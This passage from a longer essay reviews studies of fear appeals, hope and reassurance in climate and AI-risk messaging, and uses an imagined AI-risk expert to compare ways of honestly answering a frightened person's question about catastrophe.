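*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles on frightening messages, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a message that stressed a danger, such as HIV or drunk driving, and a comparison group received a milder message or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations towards what the messages recommended. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to following its advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

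| Kind of message | Samples | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement that the action works or that people can take it | 92 | 0.43 |
| Includes no such statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is and that it could happen to the reader | 78 | 0.39 |
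| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 125 | 0.23 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |

Frightening messages that mentioned efficacy had about twice the effect of those that didn't, as Witte's model predicts, but messages that offered no remedy still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message that backfired on average, which contradicts the stricter version of the model.

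Some experiments fit Witte's model much better than the averages do. According to figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues, a frightening message in Wong and Cappella's smoking study had no effect on about 280 people when efficacy was low, but a large effect (0.81) on a similar number when efficacy was high. In a small exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux, however, the frightening message worked best without an efficacy statement.

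Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, though the margin of error was wide. An expert who has already alarmed a guest therefore has little to gain by alarming him further.

Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm improved attitudes and intentions, but Tannenbaum and colleagues could not show that they changed behaviour. A talk on extinction can easily be a message of this kind, because it describes the worst possible harm but may leave the audience not knowing how that harm would reach them or what they could do about it.

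The experiments can't establish how fear works, because only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of people's fear. Messages with efficacy statements may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as recommending easier actions. Researchers still disagree about using fear appeals at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back several decades and cites critics who think that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and very rarely succeed.

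Researchers also measure what people think and intend far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, which generally found that frightening messages improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between tetanus materials with and without a frightening element.

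### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in forty years without an economic downturn. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested whether news of this progress would encourage people to do more. In the main experiment of *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how fast the world was reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, but they were also less motivated to help cut emissions and felt no more able to make a difference.

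This result is close to what Witte's model would predict, because the good news made the threat look smaller without giving readers anything to do. It is also the best evidence here that comfort can make people complacent, since the readers who felt better were the ones who wanted to do less.

However, the gap was between readers of the optimistic message and readers of the pessimistic one. Good news may have made people relax, bad news may have stirred them up, or both. Someone who hears good news at a party would usually have heard nothing about the climate otherwise, so comparing the optimistic message with the neutral one would better show the effect of comfort in that setting.

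*Is hope good for motivating collective action in the context of climate change?* (van Zomeren et al., 2019) distinguishes between hope that helps people work on a problem and hope that simply helps them feel better about it. The experiments gave more support to the second kind. A person who wants relief and finds it in a hopeful article has no further reason to sign a petition.

### Constructive hope and hope by denial

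The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala, who studies how young people cope with climate change, distinguished constructive hope, which rests on actions people could take to solve the problem, from hope that rests on denying how serious it is. As Marlon and colleagues summarise her results, young people with constructive hope did more for the environment, while those who hoped that climate change would sort itself out did less.

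Marlon and colleagues looked for the same difference among American adults. In April 2013 they asked 674 people who accepted that the world was warming what, if anything, made them hopeful that people could reduce it. About a third did not answer, and many found it easier to name reasons for doubt. The most common reason for hope was that other people were acting or becoming more aware of the problem. Some respondents trusted God or nature to deal with warming without human help, which Marlon and colleagues call false hope.

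They divided doubt in a similar way. Someone with constructive doubt thinks people could limit climate change but may not do enough, perhaps because of greed or because most people have other priorities. Someone with fatalistic doubt thinks nothing people do will matter.

In a second survey that autumn, of 1,310 Americans, people with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more likely to support climate policies and to be politically engaged, while people with false hope or fatalistic doubt were less likely to. Marlon and colleagues suggest that hope and doubt may work best together. The statement "Solar power has become very cheap, but we aren't building it fast enough" contains both, but it would probably not satisfy someone who only wanted to hear that things will be fine.

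We can't tell from a survey whether hope makes people act, because people who already campaign may become hopeful by spending time with other campaigners. Marlon and colleagues describe interviews at a climate march that asked people what gave them hope that global warming could be reduced. Some said they had no hope and had come out of a sense of duty. Others became hopeful only after they arrived and saw the crowd, so for them action came before hope. A third group named policies that governments were adopting.

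The marchers were answering nearly the same question that climate experts complain about, though it seems a reasonable one to ask people at a march.

### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of the eleven methods or to a comparison group that read a literary passage. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to cause negative emotions.

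The study measured beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and willingness to do a tedious task. In the task, people searched pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for a real tree, and people could do up to eight pages, stopping at any time. Half of participants completed all eight.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other method. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the comparison group. The message also seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who were doubtful about climate change at the start. Having people describe their actions on climate change in a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6%.

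None of the eleven methods increased tree planting in the main comparison. Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that the methods that reduced it also took the longest. People who have already spent ten minutes on a survey may not want to continue. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the methods appeared to increase planting, but some of the reductions remained. So gloomy messages may have discouraged people, or they may have reduced planting partly because they took longer.

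In a linked experiment, members of the public and academics with expertise in human behaviour predicted how American participants would respond. Neither group forecast the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing would work. Campaigners who are certain that fear or hope leads people to act should probably be less confident.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as action. Sharing a post takes a second and lets a worried person feel that they have done something. Checking rows of digits to get a tree planted on the other side of the world is dull, and the benefit is distant. A message can easily upset people enough to tell their friends without making them want to do something that takes more effort, such as writing to their MP.

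Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages had larger effects when they asked people to do something only once. A health campaign can ask for one injection, whereas climate campaigns often ask for a lifetime of small changes whose effect nobody will notice. Even personal information about the problem may not help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another comparison of many methods, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this approach.

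"Hope" also means different things in different studies. Hornsey and Fielding told people that things were getting better, which someone could take as a reason to leave the matter to others. Marlon and colleagues asked about people's existing beliefs, including the belief that humans can solve the problem if they try. News that emissions have stopped growing could therefore make people relax, even if those who believe in collective effort join more campaigns.

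Good news about the size of a danger may weaken people's wish to act, while news about something useful they can do is less likely to. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that experts should withhold comfort to keep people active, or that they should end every talk on a hopeful note.

### Worry, anxiety and what people know

Experts who explain a danger sometimes worry that the knowledge will make their listeners ill. Kühner and Zacher (2026) examined this concern in *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, distinguishing climate worry from climate anxiety. They treat climate worry as a common response that does little harm to daily life and may motivate people to act. They use "climate anxiety" for something closer to a clinical problem, in which thoughts about climate change make it hard to concentrate, work or get on with other people.

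Other researchers use the words differently. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found estimates of the share of young people affected ranging from 18% to 90%. Much of that range comes from inconsistent definitions and questionnaires. A headline that most young people have climate anxiety may therefore mean that most of them are worried, or that most are too anxious to do everyday tasks such as homework.

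Kühner and Zacher surveyed 1,152 German adults up to four times, three months apart, and tested their knowledge of climate change with two quizzes. People who knew more were more worried, as the researchers expected, but slightly less anxious, which they did not expect. Each extra correct answer on the shorter, five-question quiz was associated with 0.22 more points of worry on a five-point scale and 0.11 fewer points of anxiety on a seven-point scale. Average anxiety was low, at 1.7.

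Kühner and Zacher surveyed the same people repeatedly, so they could also check whether a person's feelings differed when they knew more than usual. People were very slightly more worried when they scored above their own average on only one of the two quizzes, and their anxiety did not differ with their score on either.

The design can therefore show that well-informed people tend to differ from badly informed ones, but not that teaching people about the climate makes them less anxious. Calm people may find it easier to read about the subject, and people who have trouble concentrating may do worse on quizzes. Kühner and Zacher write that spreading climate knowledge "carries no downside", but their results can't establish that. The results are still mildly encouraging for Priya, because they give no sign that informed people are more likely to be incapacitated by fear. However, climate knowledge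 includes knowing about remedies, and someone who learns about AI risk may learn of fewer.

In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hopeful message would reduce anxiety. The study included 1,039 Americans aged 14 to 18, and the analysis covered 932 of them. Each teenager watched one of three videos, just under two minutes long, in which a 16-year-old actor spoke to the camera. In the hopeful version, she described getting the mayor to add bike lanes. In the defeatist version, she said that nobody cared and she didn't know what to do. In the third, she talked about a favourite book.

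The teenagers who saw the hopeful video had the largest gains in hope, which they rated from 0 to 100, and in their sense that they could help. But the hopeful video did not lower climate anxiety compared with the book video, or make them more likely to say they would do something about the climate in the next six months.

On the main questionnaire about hope, the defeatist video did as well as the hopeful one, and neither clearly raised the scores. Both did better than the book video because hope fell among the teenagers who watched it. Benoit and colleagues suggest that hearing about a book after answering questions on climate change may have seemed absurd. This is possible, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

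The anxiety result is less discouraging than it looks, because the questionnaire asked about things such as nightmares and trouble sleeping, and the teenagers filled it in again minutes after the video, before they had slept. A fair test of whether hope relieves this kind of anxiety would have to follow people for weeks, though patients' relief after a reassuring consultation often fades within that time. The video did change what was on their minds, at least briefly. When asked for the first word that came to mind about climate change, viewers of the hopeful version most often wrote "hope", and viewers of the defeatist version most often wrote "death".

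### Frightening and hopeful messages about AI

Far fewer people have tested messages about AI. Johanna, who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's degree at Oxford. One group read nothing about AI. The others read one of three versions of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One version focused on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

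The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the group that read nothing. It also led to the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible, which weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as Witte's model predicts. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely than the comparison group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about AI risk.

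Johanna acknowledges that she tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes some chance findings likely, and that she had trouble choosing the right statistics. A commenter pointed out that with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Still, people who read the hopeful article were no more complacent than those who read nothing. Unlike the emissions news, that article told readers about a grave danger before telling them that people were working on it.

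Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should not lead with extinction. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and think three habits of mind get in the way. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. It is much easier to imagine losing a job to AI, or having a child who comes to depend on a chatbot.

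In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at showing which of several messages people prefer, but it can't show that the least popular one has no effect. Its results are therefore compatible with Johanna, who compared an article about catastrophe with no article and found that it changed people's views. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anybody signed a petition or called a politician, and AI has been in the news a great deal since they ran the test.

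Their claim about death has weak support. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders that they will die. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about frightening messages and confirmed none. In same-day measurements, messages that used the word "death" appeared to have less effect than the rest (0.16 against 0.34), but the difference was within the margin of error.

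Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect jobs and children, such as compulsory safety tests, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots. Starting with jobs may be sensible for a campaign, but it is less useful to Priya, because Tom has asked her whether AI will kill his children and would notice if she talked about jobs instead.

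### When a higher risk weakens the case for action

People who want others to take existential risk seriously often stress how high it is. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this can undermine their argument. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* summarises his response to longtermists, who think protecting the very long-term future is among the most important things we can do. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one. Saving it now would then secure a shorter future than longtermists suppose.

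As a simplified example, suppose that every century is equally valuable, that the risk of extinction is the same in each, and that we can reduce the risk only in this century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to complete five centuries, counting this one, when the risk is 20% per century (1 divided by 0.2), and fifty when the risk is 2%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds an average of five years in the first case and fifty years in the second.

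| Risk of extinction | Centuries completed, on average, if humanity survives this one | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2% in every century | 50 | 50 years | 10 years |
| 20% in this century, 1% in each later one | 100 | 100 years | 200 years |

One could object that a large risk is easier to reduce than a small one. If the same effort removes a tenth of the risk in either case, it cuts a 20% risk to 18% and a 2% risk to 1.8%, and the gain is ten years in both cases. The pessimist's case is then as strong as the optimist's, but no stronger, which is still a problem for anyone who thought that a higher risk made the work more urgent.

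Many longtermists reply that the risk will not stay the same, because we live in an unusually dangerous period and later centuries will be much safer if we survive it. In the last row of the table, the risk falls from 20% to 1% after this century, which makes reducing it now far more valuable than in either of the other cases. The argument therefore depends on whether the danger is temporary. People have a reason to expect the risk to fall if they think a well-behaved superintelligent AI would protect humanity from other disasters, but not if they expect each new technology to bring a new way to destroy the world.

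The argument also matters less to people who mainly care about those alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by one percentage point saves 80 million of them on average, however dangerous later centuries are. Tom asked about his children, and he would want Priya to reduce the risk to them even if humanity had only five centuries left.

Thorstad's point is about what people ought to conclude, whereas the experiments tested how they respond. Readers of Johanna's frightening article thought the risk was higher and were more in favour of a pause, so they apparently didn't reason that a riskier world was less worth saving. Thorstad calls for balance and "an avoidance of panic and exaggeration". But an expert who thinks the risk is 20% can't call it 2% to make a better argument or to help Tom sleep.

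## Ways to answer a request for reassurance

People who are often asked for reassurance have worked out their own replies, and campaign groups publish guides for volunteers who will be asked too. Almost all of this advice comes from experience. Researchers have tested parts of it, such as listening and offering people something to do, but apparently never with someone who had just asked whether a catastrophe was coming.

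### Advice from people who hear the question

Johnstone thinks an expert should begin by welcoming the question. In her OnlySky article, she advises anyone who hears "is it really that bad?" from a guest to hide their surprise and agree that the subject is important. They should then ask what the guest means by "bad", what the guest has heard, and which changes to their way of life the guest dreads most. If a guest is worried about her basement, for example, Johnstone can talk about local flooding, which is easier than judging the whole climate and more useful to the guest. But these questions prolong the discussion for a guest who only wanted to close the subject.

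Johnstone also talks about what she has changed in her own life and what she would like to change but hasn't yet. She thinks admitting the gaps makes her a fellow problem solver rather than an adviser, so she can encourage people without preaching. This approach suits climate change better than AI, because Priya can't reduce the risk from AI by making a change at home, such as insulating her loft. If she tells Tom that she still pays into a pension, he learns very little about the danger.

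Listening first is one of six recommendations in *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group. The others include using plain words, telling the story of how you came to be worried, and admitting that nobody has all the answers. Johnstone asks questions so that she can answer the right one, whereas the guide suggests listening because other people's concerns can provide "natural entry points" for your own. A worry about unemployment, for instance, is often a worry about losing control of one's life, which leads on to humanity losing control of AI. That is sometimes true, but a man who is afraid of losing his job at a call centre may be afraid only of that, and he could feel ignored if the conversation turned to extinction.

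The same guide warns that a speaker who offers no hope will leave people hopeless. One hopeful fact it suggests is that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release. The US government renamed that institute in 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. Good news about AI goes out of date quickly, so speakers should check that it is still true before using it to comfort people.

In an interview with The Nature Conservancy, the American environmental charity where she is chief scientist, Katharine Hayhoe said she starts with mutual respect, then finds something both people truly agree on, then offers hope. She once got talking with a man who had noticed her knitting. He rejected climate science, but he owned no car, took one international flight a year and built his family's furniture out of packing crates. She told him she would rather everyone lived like him, even if they rejected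 the science too. The story is a good example of how to talk to someone who disagrees, but a frightened person asking for reassurance already agrees with her about the danger and needs something else.

Hayhoe recommends that people who are running out of hope join a group, because "by acting, we can actually give ourselves hope." James McClintock, an Antarctic biologist in the same interview, prefers to interrupt a gloomy conversation with good news, such as a solar field in Alabama that will power 20,000 homes. The United States has more than 130 million households, so this news is true and cheerful but gives a listener almost no idea whether emissions will fall fast enough.

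ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to regulate the most dangerous AI, also tells its supporters to start from what the other person already cares about. *Talking to friends and the public* suggests comparisons with bridges and aircraft, which engineers have to prove safe before anyone uses them. It advises supporters to finish with a concrete next step, and to respond to sceptics by "bridging", which means acknowledging the person's point, connecting it to the campaign's main message, and then giving the information the supporter wanted to give. ControlAI also advises them to "appear calm and reasonable". This is sensible for a campaigner, but it makes their calm even less useful to a listener trying to judge the danger from it.

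Other advice is for friends of people who already feel doomed. The psychologist Emma Lawrance, who leads a centre on climate and mental health at Imperial College London, told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication in 2024 that it helps to find out what lies behind the feeling, which may be fear or not knowing what anyone can do. She recommends compassion in either case, and tells friends not to take on the burden of changing someone's mind. A friend who follows this advice acknowledges the fear but promises nothing about the outcome, which is a drawback for someone who wanted a forecast.

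Susan Joy Hassol, who was senior science writer for three US national climate assessments, forecasts in the same article that temperatures should stop rising once emissions reach zero, so people can still avoid a global catastrophe. Asked in effect whether they will, she answers, "I'm not sure." She compares giving up to missing your exit on the motorway and deciding never to leave it. Her answer is unusually honest because it separates what people can do from what they will do, although an anxious listener may remember only the encouraging half. Priya would find her answer hard to copy, since AI researchers don't agree on what the equivalent of zero emissions would be.

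Finally, an expert can agree to change the subject. Hayhoe walks away from conversations she doesn't expect to be constructive. Torkington's *The 6 psychological responses to climate change* quotes her advice for talking to relatives who dismiss climate change altogether, which is to say "I'm sorry, you're wrong, and let's talk about something else."

When Tom said "We'll muddle through, though, won't we?", Priya could have gently answered "I hope so" and offered him some cake. That answer expresses a wish without making a claim about the danger. A frightened person might feel brushed off by it, so she could add that she is happy to give him a longer answer later.

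### What researchers have tested

The largest recent trial studied a workshop rather than a conversation. In *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026) studied 1,845 students at ten French universities, who all attended a mandatory three-hour session on climate change. The students discussed ways of cutting emissions, entered their own carbon footprints into a simulation and saw how much each choice would achieve. The researchers randomly assigned groups to fill in a survey either just before or just after the session.

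Students surveyed after the workshop knew more about where emissions come from. Their support for three costly climate policies, such as a tax that would double the price of beef, was about 7 percentage points higher. They were also 8 points more likely to pick a positive emotion, such as hope or calm, when asked how climate change made them feel. So people can become better informed and slightly more cheerful without anybody promising them that things will be fine. Bradley and colleagues found no sign that the workshop made students more willing to donate to a climate charity. Some students may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted after spending three hours with them, and only 18% answered a follow-up survey six weeks later.

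The new support came mostly from students who had become convinced that the policies would work, as Witte's model would predict.

**Giving people something to do.** Hayhoe says that acting brings hope, and Hassol says that the more she acts, the better she feels. That may be true for them, but some young people have reacted differently. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* involved 86 girls aged 15 or 16 at one school. To make them feel more capable of helping the environment, half were sent weekly messages, and most of that half also went on a field trip. They came to feel more capable than the other girls, but they also became more anxious about the environment. The increase was about as large as the girls' average anxiety score at the start.

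The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* describes a similar pattern over a longer period. Teenagers who had done more for the environment than usual were more distressed at the next survey, possibly because they read more bad news as they became more involved. Those who had been more distressed than usual did less a year later. An expert shouldn't promise that a task will make someone feel better, though neither study shows that people should stop acting.

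Talking about the climate may be less upsetting for younger children. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which elementary school children made art and held philosophical discussions about climate change. The sessions did not reduce their anxiety compared with a control group, but their anxiety did not rise either. The researchers conclude that discussing climate change in a safe setting doesn't frighten children, although a small pilot could easily miss a modest effect.

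**Listening.** In *Listen for a change?* (2025), professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about illegal immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a sympathetic story about an immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. People thought better of canvassers who listened this way, but the story changed their views just as much when the canvasser didn't, and the change lasted at least five weeks.

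This finding is a problem for guides that recommend listening as a way to persuade. It is less of a problem for Johnstone, who listens to find out what the question means, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also concerned a political argument rather than a fear. If Tom mainly wants company, being liked and trusted for listening may be most of what Priya can achieve anyway.

**Climate cafés** are informal meetings where people talk about how climate change makes them feel. Jess Pepper started them in 2015, borrowing the idea from "death cafés", where strangers meet to discuss dying. Common rules include taking turns, keeping what others say confidential, welcoming every emotion, and not trying to solve one another's problems. Visitors can therefore expect emotional support, but not predictions about the climate.

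De Jong, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Climate cafés as a space for navigating climate emotions*, searched in June 2024 for academic evaluations of climate cafés and found none that qualified. They relied instead on 41 web pages, news articles and reports, in which visitors described feeling less alone, less anxious and more hopeful. Organisers disagree about whether cafés should encourage action. Twelve of the sources described cafés as free of any talk of action, sixteen said cafés should promote it, and nobody has compared the two kinds of café.

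A few small studies have looked at climate cafés. Seven British women interviewed for *What happens in climate cafes* valued having others hear their worries and take them seriously. Bryan-Carbonell and Merghani (2025) set up a student café in Toronto that combined creative activities with climate action, and surveyed 24 people before a session and 26 afterwards. They report encouraging trends, but they had no comparison group and were evaluating their own project. Unlike most party guests, people who go to a climate café have also chosen to spend an evening on their feelings about the climate, so these findings may not apply to conversations at a party.

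**Training people to talk.** In *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism*, Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned American adults to short videos on how to talk to friends about climate activism or to similar training about COVID-19 vaccines. The final sample was 622 people. A month later, those with the climate training had 38% lower odds of finding such conversations hard to start, but they hadn't clearly had more of them or taken more climate action themselves. Only half could correctly say which training they had received.

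More than nine in ten participants had been satisfied with the course, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether training works. In *Climate conversations*, Margolis describes a similar difficulty at Larger Us, a group that runs its own courses. Its trainees feel much better able to hold climate conversations, but it is hard to find out how those conversations affect the people they talk to. That effect is what matters to an expert who wants to reply well to frightened people.

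In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,263 Americans in early 2015 and surveyed 905 of them again about seven months later. People who discussed global warming more often with friends and family in the first survey gave higher estimates in the second of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Higher estimates in the first survey also predicted more discussion in the second. Worry rose as people's estimates rose, and talking more was also linked directly to greater worry.

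The effects were small. A one-standard-deviation difference in how often people talked was associated with a 0.08-standard-deviation difference in their later estimates. The survey couldn't rule out other causes, such as a news story that made people both talk and worry. Goldberg and colleagues found no support for the idea that ordinary conversation about the climate mostly soothes people. Such conversation seems to inform them a little, and what they learn is worrying.

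The way people talk about a problem may matter more than how often they talk about it. In *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change* (Ojala and Bengtsson, 2019), 705 older teenagers described how their parents and friends talked with them about problems in society. Those who reported a supportive style focused on solutions were more likely to cope by thinking about what they could do, or by finding reasons for hope without denying the problem. Those who reported a style that was both dismissive and full of doom and gloom were more likely to play climate change down, and teenagers who played it down did less for the environment.

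Ojala and Bengtsson found that parents who were dismissive about climate change also tended to be gloomy about it. A father who sometimes says "it'll never happen" and at other times "we're all done for anyway" gives his daughter no reason to discuss the problem in either case. How fathers talked was particularly important in explaining whether teenagers played the problem down. But the study relied on teenagers' own accounts, and those who don't want to think about the climate may remember their parents as more dismissive than they were.

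Counsellors use **motivational interviewing** to help people find their own reasons to change a habit. They ask questions and repeat back what the person has told them instead of giving orders. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* cites strong evidence that the method improves people's health behaviour, and researchers have tried it on energy use. *Using Motivational Interviewing to reduce threats in conversations about environmental behavior* (2015) studied 68 filmed conversations in which one person gave another feedback about their environmental habits. People who used the method argued, confronted and suggested less. Listeners who heard more arguing, confronting and suggesting voiced fewer reasons to change, but they didn't defend their old habits any more than others did.

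In a related field experiment, *Watch your language!*, Klonek and Kauffeld compared 49 recorded conversations by trained interviewers with those of a control group. People's statements about their commitment to change were related to their later behaviour. A counsellor can leave much of the talking to someone who wastes electricity, because that person knows why he leaves the lights on. Tom can't work out the danger from AI by examining his own motives, so Priya would have to give him some information about it.

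Campaigners have also used this style of conversation door to door. Neighbours United, a Canadian environmental group, completed 796 long conversations about renewable energy in the town of Trail between 2020 and 2022. It counts 264 people as having moved significantly towards its position, or 40% of those who had room to move. There was apparently no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their answers after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

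### Four answers for Tom

Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years. She could answer Tom's question about himself and his children in four ways.

1. **Flat comfort.** "You'll be fine. People always panic about new technology."
2. **Flat warning.** "I don't know how to tell you this, but it could kill all of us, your children included."
3. **Facts alone.** "I'd say there's a 10% chance that it kills everyone in the next fifty years. Some of my colleagues would say under 1%, and others over half."
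4. **A fuller reply.** "Do you mean whether they'll live, or whether they'll find work?" Tom means whether they'll live. "That frightens me too. I think they probably will, but I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone at about one in ten, and people I respect would give very different figures. If you'd like to do something, I can tell you what I'd ask your MP for. One letter won't change the odds much."

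| Reply | What Tom learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat comfort | Priya wants him to feel better | The danger, and any good reason to feel better |
| Flat warning | The worst that could happen | That she thinks survival is nine times as likely |
| Facts alone | The odds, and how far experts disagree | How she feels about them, and anything he could do |
| A fuller reply | The likely outcome, the odds, her own fear and one possible step | Her reasons, and the danger that his children live but are much worse off |

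Tom can't learn Priya's estimate of the risk from the comforting reply or the warning, because she could give either one whether she thought the risk was 1% or 40%. The other two replies would change if her estimate did.

Replying with only the facts is better than it may seem. Some people want a number and would find anything more intrusive, and Priya can give one in ten seconds at a noisy party. But Tom then has to decide for himself whether 10% is a lot, and her calm may also unsettle him.

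The fuller reply tries to do four things, and nobody has tested the combination. Priya can leave out most of it. She doesn't need to ask what Tom means if it is obvious, mention her own fear if he seems calm, or suggest something to do if he doesn't want that. She should keep the forecast, because that is what he asked for. If he stays to talk, she should probably explain how she arrived at her estimate before offering more sympathy, since the medical studies suggest that explanations reassure people for longer than warmth does. She might also tell him why some of her colleagues think she is wrong, which could comfort him more than anything else she can honestly say.

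### What can go wrong with the fuller reply

Offering Tom something to do can mislead him. Suppose that 100,000 letters would persuade Parliament to pass a law that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, and that each letter contributes equally. Tom's letter then lowers the risk to each of his children by one in a hundred million. Across eight billion people, that saves an average of 80 lives, so the letter is well worth sending. But the risk to his children is still 10% for any practical purpose. Priya mentions that one letter won't change much because letting him believe it will make them noticeably safer would give him false comfort.

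An expert's suggestion can hurt people who can't follow it. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a campaign that urges vaccination on people who can't afford it. Such a campaign can't change what they do, and if it presents vaccination as a moral duty, it shifts the blame from those who could have helped onto them. A climate expert who tells a tenant to replace the boiler makes the same mistake, because only the landlord can do that.

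Asking what someone means can also feel like avoiding the question. A guest who has worked up the courage to ask whether his children will survive may not want to hear "and what does survival mean to you?" Priya's question is better because it offers Tom two plain alternatives and he can answer in a word. She could also give a short answer first by saying, "Probably, though I'm not certain. Which part worries you?" Then he has learned something even if somebody interrupts them. She should ask only once, because a second question before any answer will look like stalling.

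Guides written by campaigners raise a different difficulty. If Tom doubts that the danger is real, a supporter following ControlAI's advice would acknowledge his doubt and then quote the heads of AI companies who have said they are worried. The quotations are relevant evidence, and the guide also tells supporters to admit uncertainty and present several viewpoints "when appropriate". But the quotations would have been selected to convince Tom, and someone could use the same technique to calm him down by quoting only experts who think the danger is tiny.

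Motivational interviewers are also selective, paying particular attention to whatever a person says in favour of changing. That is reasonable when a smoker has come to them for help with giving up, but Tom came for an answer. Priya may hope that he will write to his MP, and she can tell him so, but she should first give him an estimate that he could use to decide against writing.

### Children, friends, journalists and officials

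A nine-year-old who asks Priya whether AI is going to kill everyone probably can't do much with a percentage. Priya can answer "I don't think so", which is true by her own estimate. She can then ask what the child has heard, which may be something from a film, and say that AI risk is a real problem that adults are working on. This reassures the child without going beyond what Priya believes. A Swedish radio interview about young people and the climate, summarised by Maria Ojala's university, Örebro University, recommends much the same approach. Adults should listen, take responsibility, set an example and point out real opportunities for change. A child may enjoy helping, but shouldn't be left thinking that the outcome depends on her. Priya can tell a sixteen-year-old the odds if he asks for them. If she leaves them out, he may find them online that evening.

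A friend in distress needs sympathy before a forecast. If a friend rings Priya at midnight in tears about the climate, a range of likely temperatures or a list of organisations to join won't help him at that moment. She can follow the climate café rule against solving people's problems, tell him that it frightens her as well, and stay on the line. Neal and Radomsky's experiment suggests that people find supportive replies more helpful than a refusal to reassure them. If he asks for the odds, she should still give them truthfully. If he has asked her the same thing every night for a fortnight, a new answer is unlikely to help, and she can kindly say so and suggest that he talk to a doctor. She should suggest a doctor straight away if he can't work or eat, and get urgent help if he talks about harming himself.

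When a journalist asks on behalf of an audience, Priya can't find out what each person is afraid of, and an editor may cut her answer to one sentence. So she should put the likely outcome and the odds in the same sentence, as in her reply to Tom, and avoid saying "we'll probably be fine" on its own, even as a preamble. Before the interview, she can ask whether it will end with a question about hope, so that she has time to think of something both hopeful and true, such as a safety test that works. She can also answer that question as Marvel did, by saying it is the wrong one. She should be more careful about mentioning her own fear than she would be at a party, because "AI scientist terrified" is a tempting headline and readers would learn nothing about the odds from it.

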